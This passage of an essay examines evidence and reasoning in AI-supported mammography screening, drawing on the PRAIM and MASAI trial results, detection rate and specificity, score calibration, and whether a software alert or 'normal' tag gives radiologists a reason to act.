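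Radiologists made the final decision in every case. In the software group, 2,233 alerts appeared after a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious. The radiologists changed their verdict after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were mistakes, because finding out takes two or three years of follow-up.

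Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. The software alone would have decided 56.7% of all scans. Compared with the group without the software, they estimated that the number of cancers found would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower. This is the closest the study came to full deferral, where the machine decides some cases alone, but the result was calculated rather than observed in a trial.

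The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled 105,934 women and assigned them at random to two groups. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, but they still made the decision. Because the score determined how many radiologists read a scan, the trial tested when a second reader is worthwhile.

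The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with the software (82 against 93), but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this reduction was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that less reading (44% less, by Lund University's figure) did not lead to many more interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that there were fewer as a result.

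The detection rate, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, was 80.5% with the software (6.4/(6.4 + 1.55)) and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women got a correct negative result. If the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the detection rate with the software would still have been 78.4%. So most of the improvement comes from finding extra cancers at screening, some of which might otherwise have appeared at the next round or never caused harm.

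*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the detection of extra cancers in MASAI as a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The benefit in PRAIM is less clear, because more than half of the increase was in cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, and some of these would never have spread.

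A larger trial has begun in Britain. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years. The trial will test whether one specialist is enough for most scans, and a specialist will still see every scan.

### Clearing a cutoff without opening the image

About six in 1,000 women in PRAIM turned out to have breast cancer. So before anyone looks at a woman's scan, the probability that she has no cancer is about 0.994. If a program calls a scan normal whenever that probability is above 0.99, it could clear every woman without opening an image.

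A program that cleared every woman would be right 99.4% of the time but would find no cancers. In MASAI, two radiologists reading without software found 73.8% of cancers and cleared 98.5% of healthy women, which made them right about 98.3% of the time, less often than the program.

The 0.994 also depends on which cancers one counts. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews studies in which 0.64% to 0.71% of women had cancer, counting only cancers found by screening, or 0.71% to 1.22% when interval cancers were included. At 1.22%, the probability that an unread scan is normal is 0.988, which falls below the cutoff.

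A Bayesian can reply, as with the lottery ticket, that the cutoff is too low. With the losses used earlier, the software should pass a scan as normal only if the probability of cancer is below about 0.0005, which means a cutoff of about 0.9995. The probability that a woman whose scan is unread has no cancer is well below that. But in a group where only one woman in 10,000 had cancer, this probability would be 0.9999, which is above even the higher cutoff. It would then be sensible not to screen the group at all. It would still be wrong to take a woman's mammogram, leave it unread and tell her it looked normal, because she would have been told the same thing if she had cancer.

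That makes the verdict insensitive, like the verdict against Elwood at the rodeo. Vara MG's "normal" tag is much better in this respect. Of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found in PRAIM, only 45 (1.6%) were in scans with the tag. If a woman with the tag had had a cancer that radiologists could find, the software would most probably not have tagged her scan. The evidence doesn't cover cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

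In medicine, "sensitivity" means the detection rate, which is the proportion of women with cancer whose cancer the test finds. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would not have held it in the closest situation where it was false. A high detection rate is good evidence of sensitivity in the philosophers' sense but does not guarantee it. Suppose a test finds 95% of large tumours and 40% of small ones, and half of all tumours are small. Its detection rate is 67.5%. For a healthy woman, the closest situation in which she has cancer is presumably one in which a small tumour has just begun to grow. The test would probably have missed that tumour, so the belief that she is healthy is not sensitive, even though the test finds most cancers.

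The detection rate also helps us judge only negative results. A program that flagged every scan would have a detection rate of 100%, but its alarms, like the other program's reassurances, would not depend on whether the woman had cancer. To judge an alarm, we need to know whether it would have gone off had the woman been healthy. The relevant figure is specificity, the share of healthy women whom the test clears.

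### Whether the software's confidence gives the radiologist a reason

Babushkina and Votsis (2022), in *Epistemo-ethical constraints on AI-human decision making for diagnostic purposes*, imagine a doctor whose software reports "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, and 5% tuberculosis". She infers first that her patient most likely has pneumonia, then that he does have it, and prescribes treatment. They question the second inference, because what matters to the patient is whether he really has pneumonia, and a mistake could kill him.

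An output of 85% doesn't let her know that he has pneumonia, so under the knowledge norm she can't use "he has pneumonia" as her reason for treating him. But the 85% probability may itself be enough to justify starting treatment, and if she keeps the 10% chance of cancer in mind, she will also arrange a test for it. The second inference is dangerous mainly because it makes that test look pointless.

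Her first inference needs support too, because the software's 85% may not be the probability for this patient. Suppose a mammography program learned from a collection in which half the scans showed cancer, and its scores are calibrated for that collection. A score of 0.85 then means that the image has raised the odds of cancer from 1 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1. In screening, the odds start at 6 to 994, and multiplying them by 5.7 gives odds equivalent to a probability of only about 3%. That is reason to look at the scan carefully, but a radiologist would be badly wrong to tell the woman that she was 85% likely to have cancer.

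Software updates can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that one version of a program gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. Vara's developers updated their models three times during PRAIM. After an update, radiologists may have to relearn from experience how seriously to take a score.

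Babushkina and Votsis want doctors to understand how such systems reach their outputs and to judge those outputs alongside other evidence. The second demand seems more important. Doctors rely on blood tests without knowing much of the chemistry, and a well-documented record on similar patients can be reason enough to take a result seriously. But some understanding of the method helps when conditions change, because a doctor who knows what a test responds to can more easily notice that its record no longer applies.

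A radiologist who uses Vara MG sees alerts and tags instead of scores, and PRAIM provides a track record for them. Of the 2,233 alerts that appeared, at least 204, or 9%, concerned women with cancer. If she knows this figure, she can cite it as a reason for looking again. She shouldn't discount it just because she found nothing suspicious, since alerts appear only after a radiologist has reached that verdict and the 9% already takes it into account. She can discount it if she has more specific evidence, such as an older scan showing that the marked spot hasn't changed for years. But she needs to know whether the software also used that scan, or she may count the same evidence twice.

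An alert also directs the radiologist to a particular part of the image. If she then sees a cluster of white specks there, she can show the specks to the consensus conference as her own reason for a recall, and her case no longer has to rest on the software's confidence.

By contrast, the "normal" tag doesn't point to anything the radiologist can check, so she either relies on its record or reads the scan as if the tag weren't there. The radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 on scans with neither a tag nor an alert, though tagged scans may be easier to read. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls by making radiologists less inclined to suspect a tagged scan. The same effect could make them miss cancers. Among tagged scans, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the software group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control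 group. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomly assigned, so the difference may be due to chance or to other differences between the groups. But if the tag does make radiologists less careful, their reading is a weaker check on the software than it appears, and the cancers they miss in tagged scans will make the tag look more reliable than it is.
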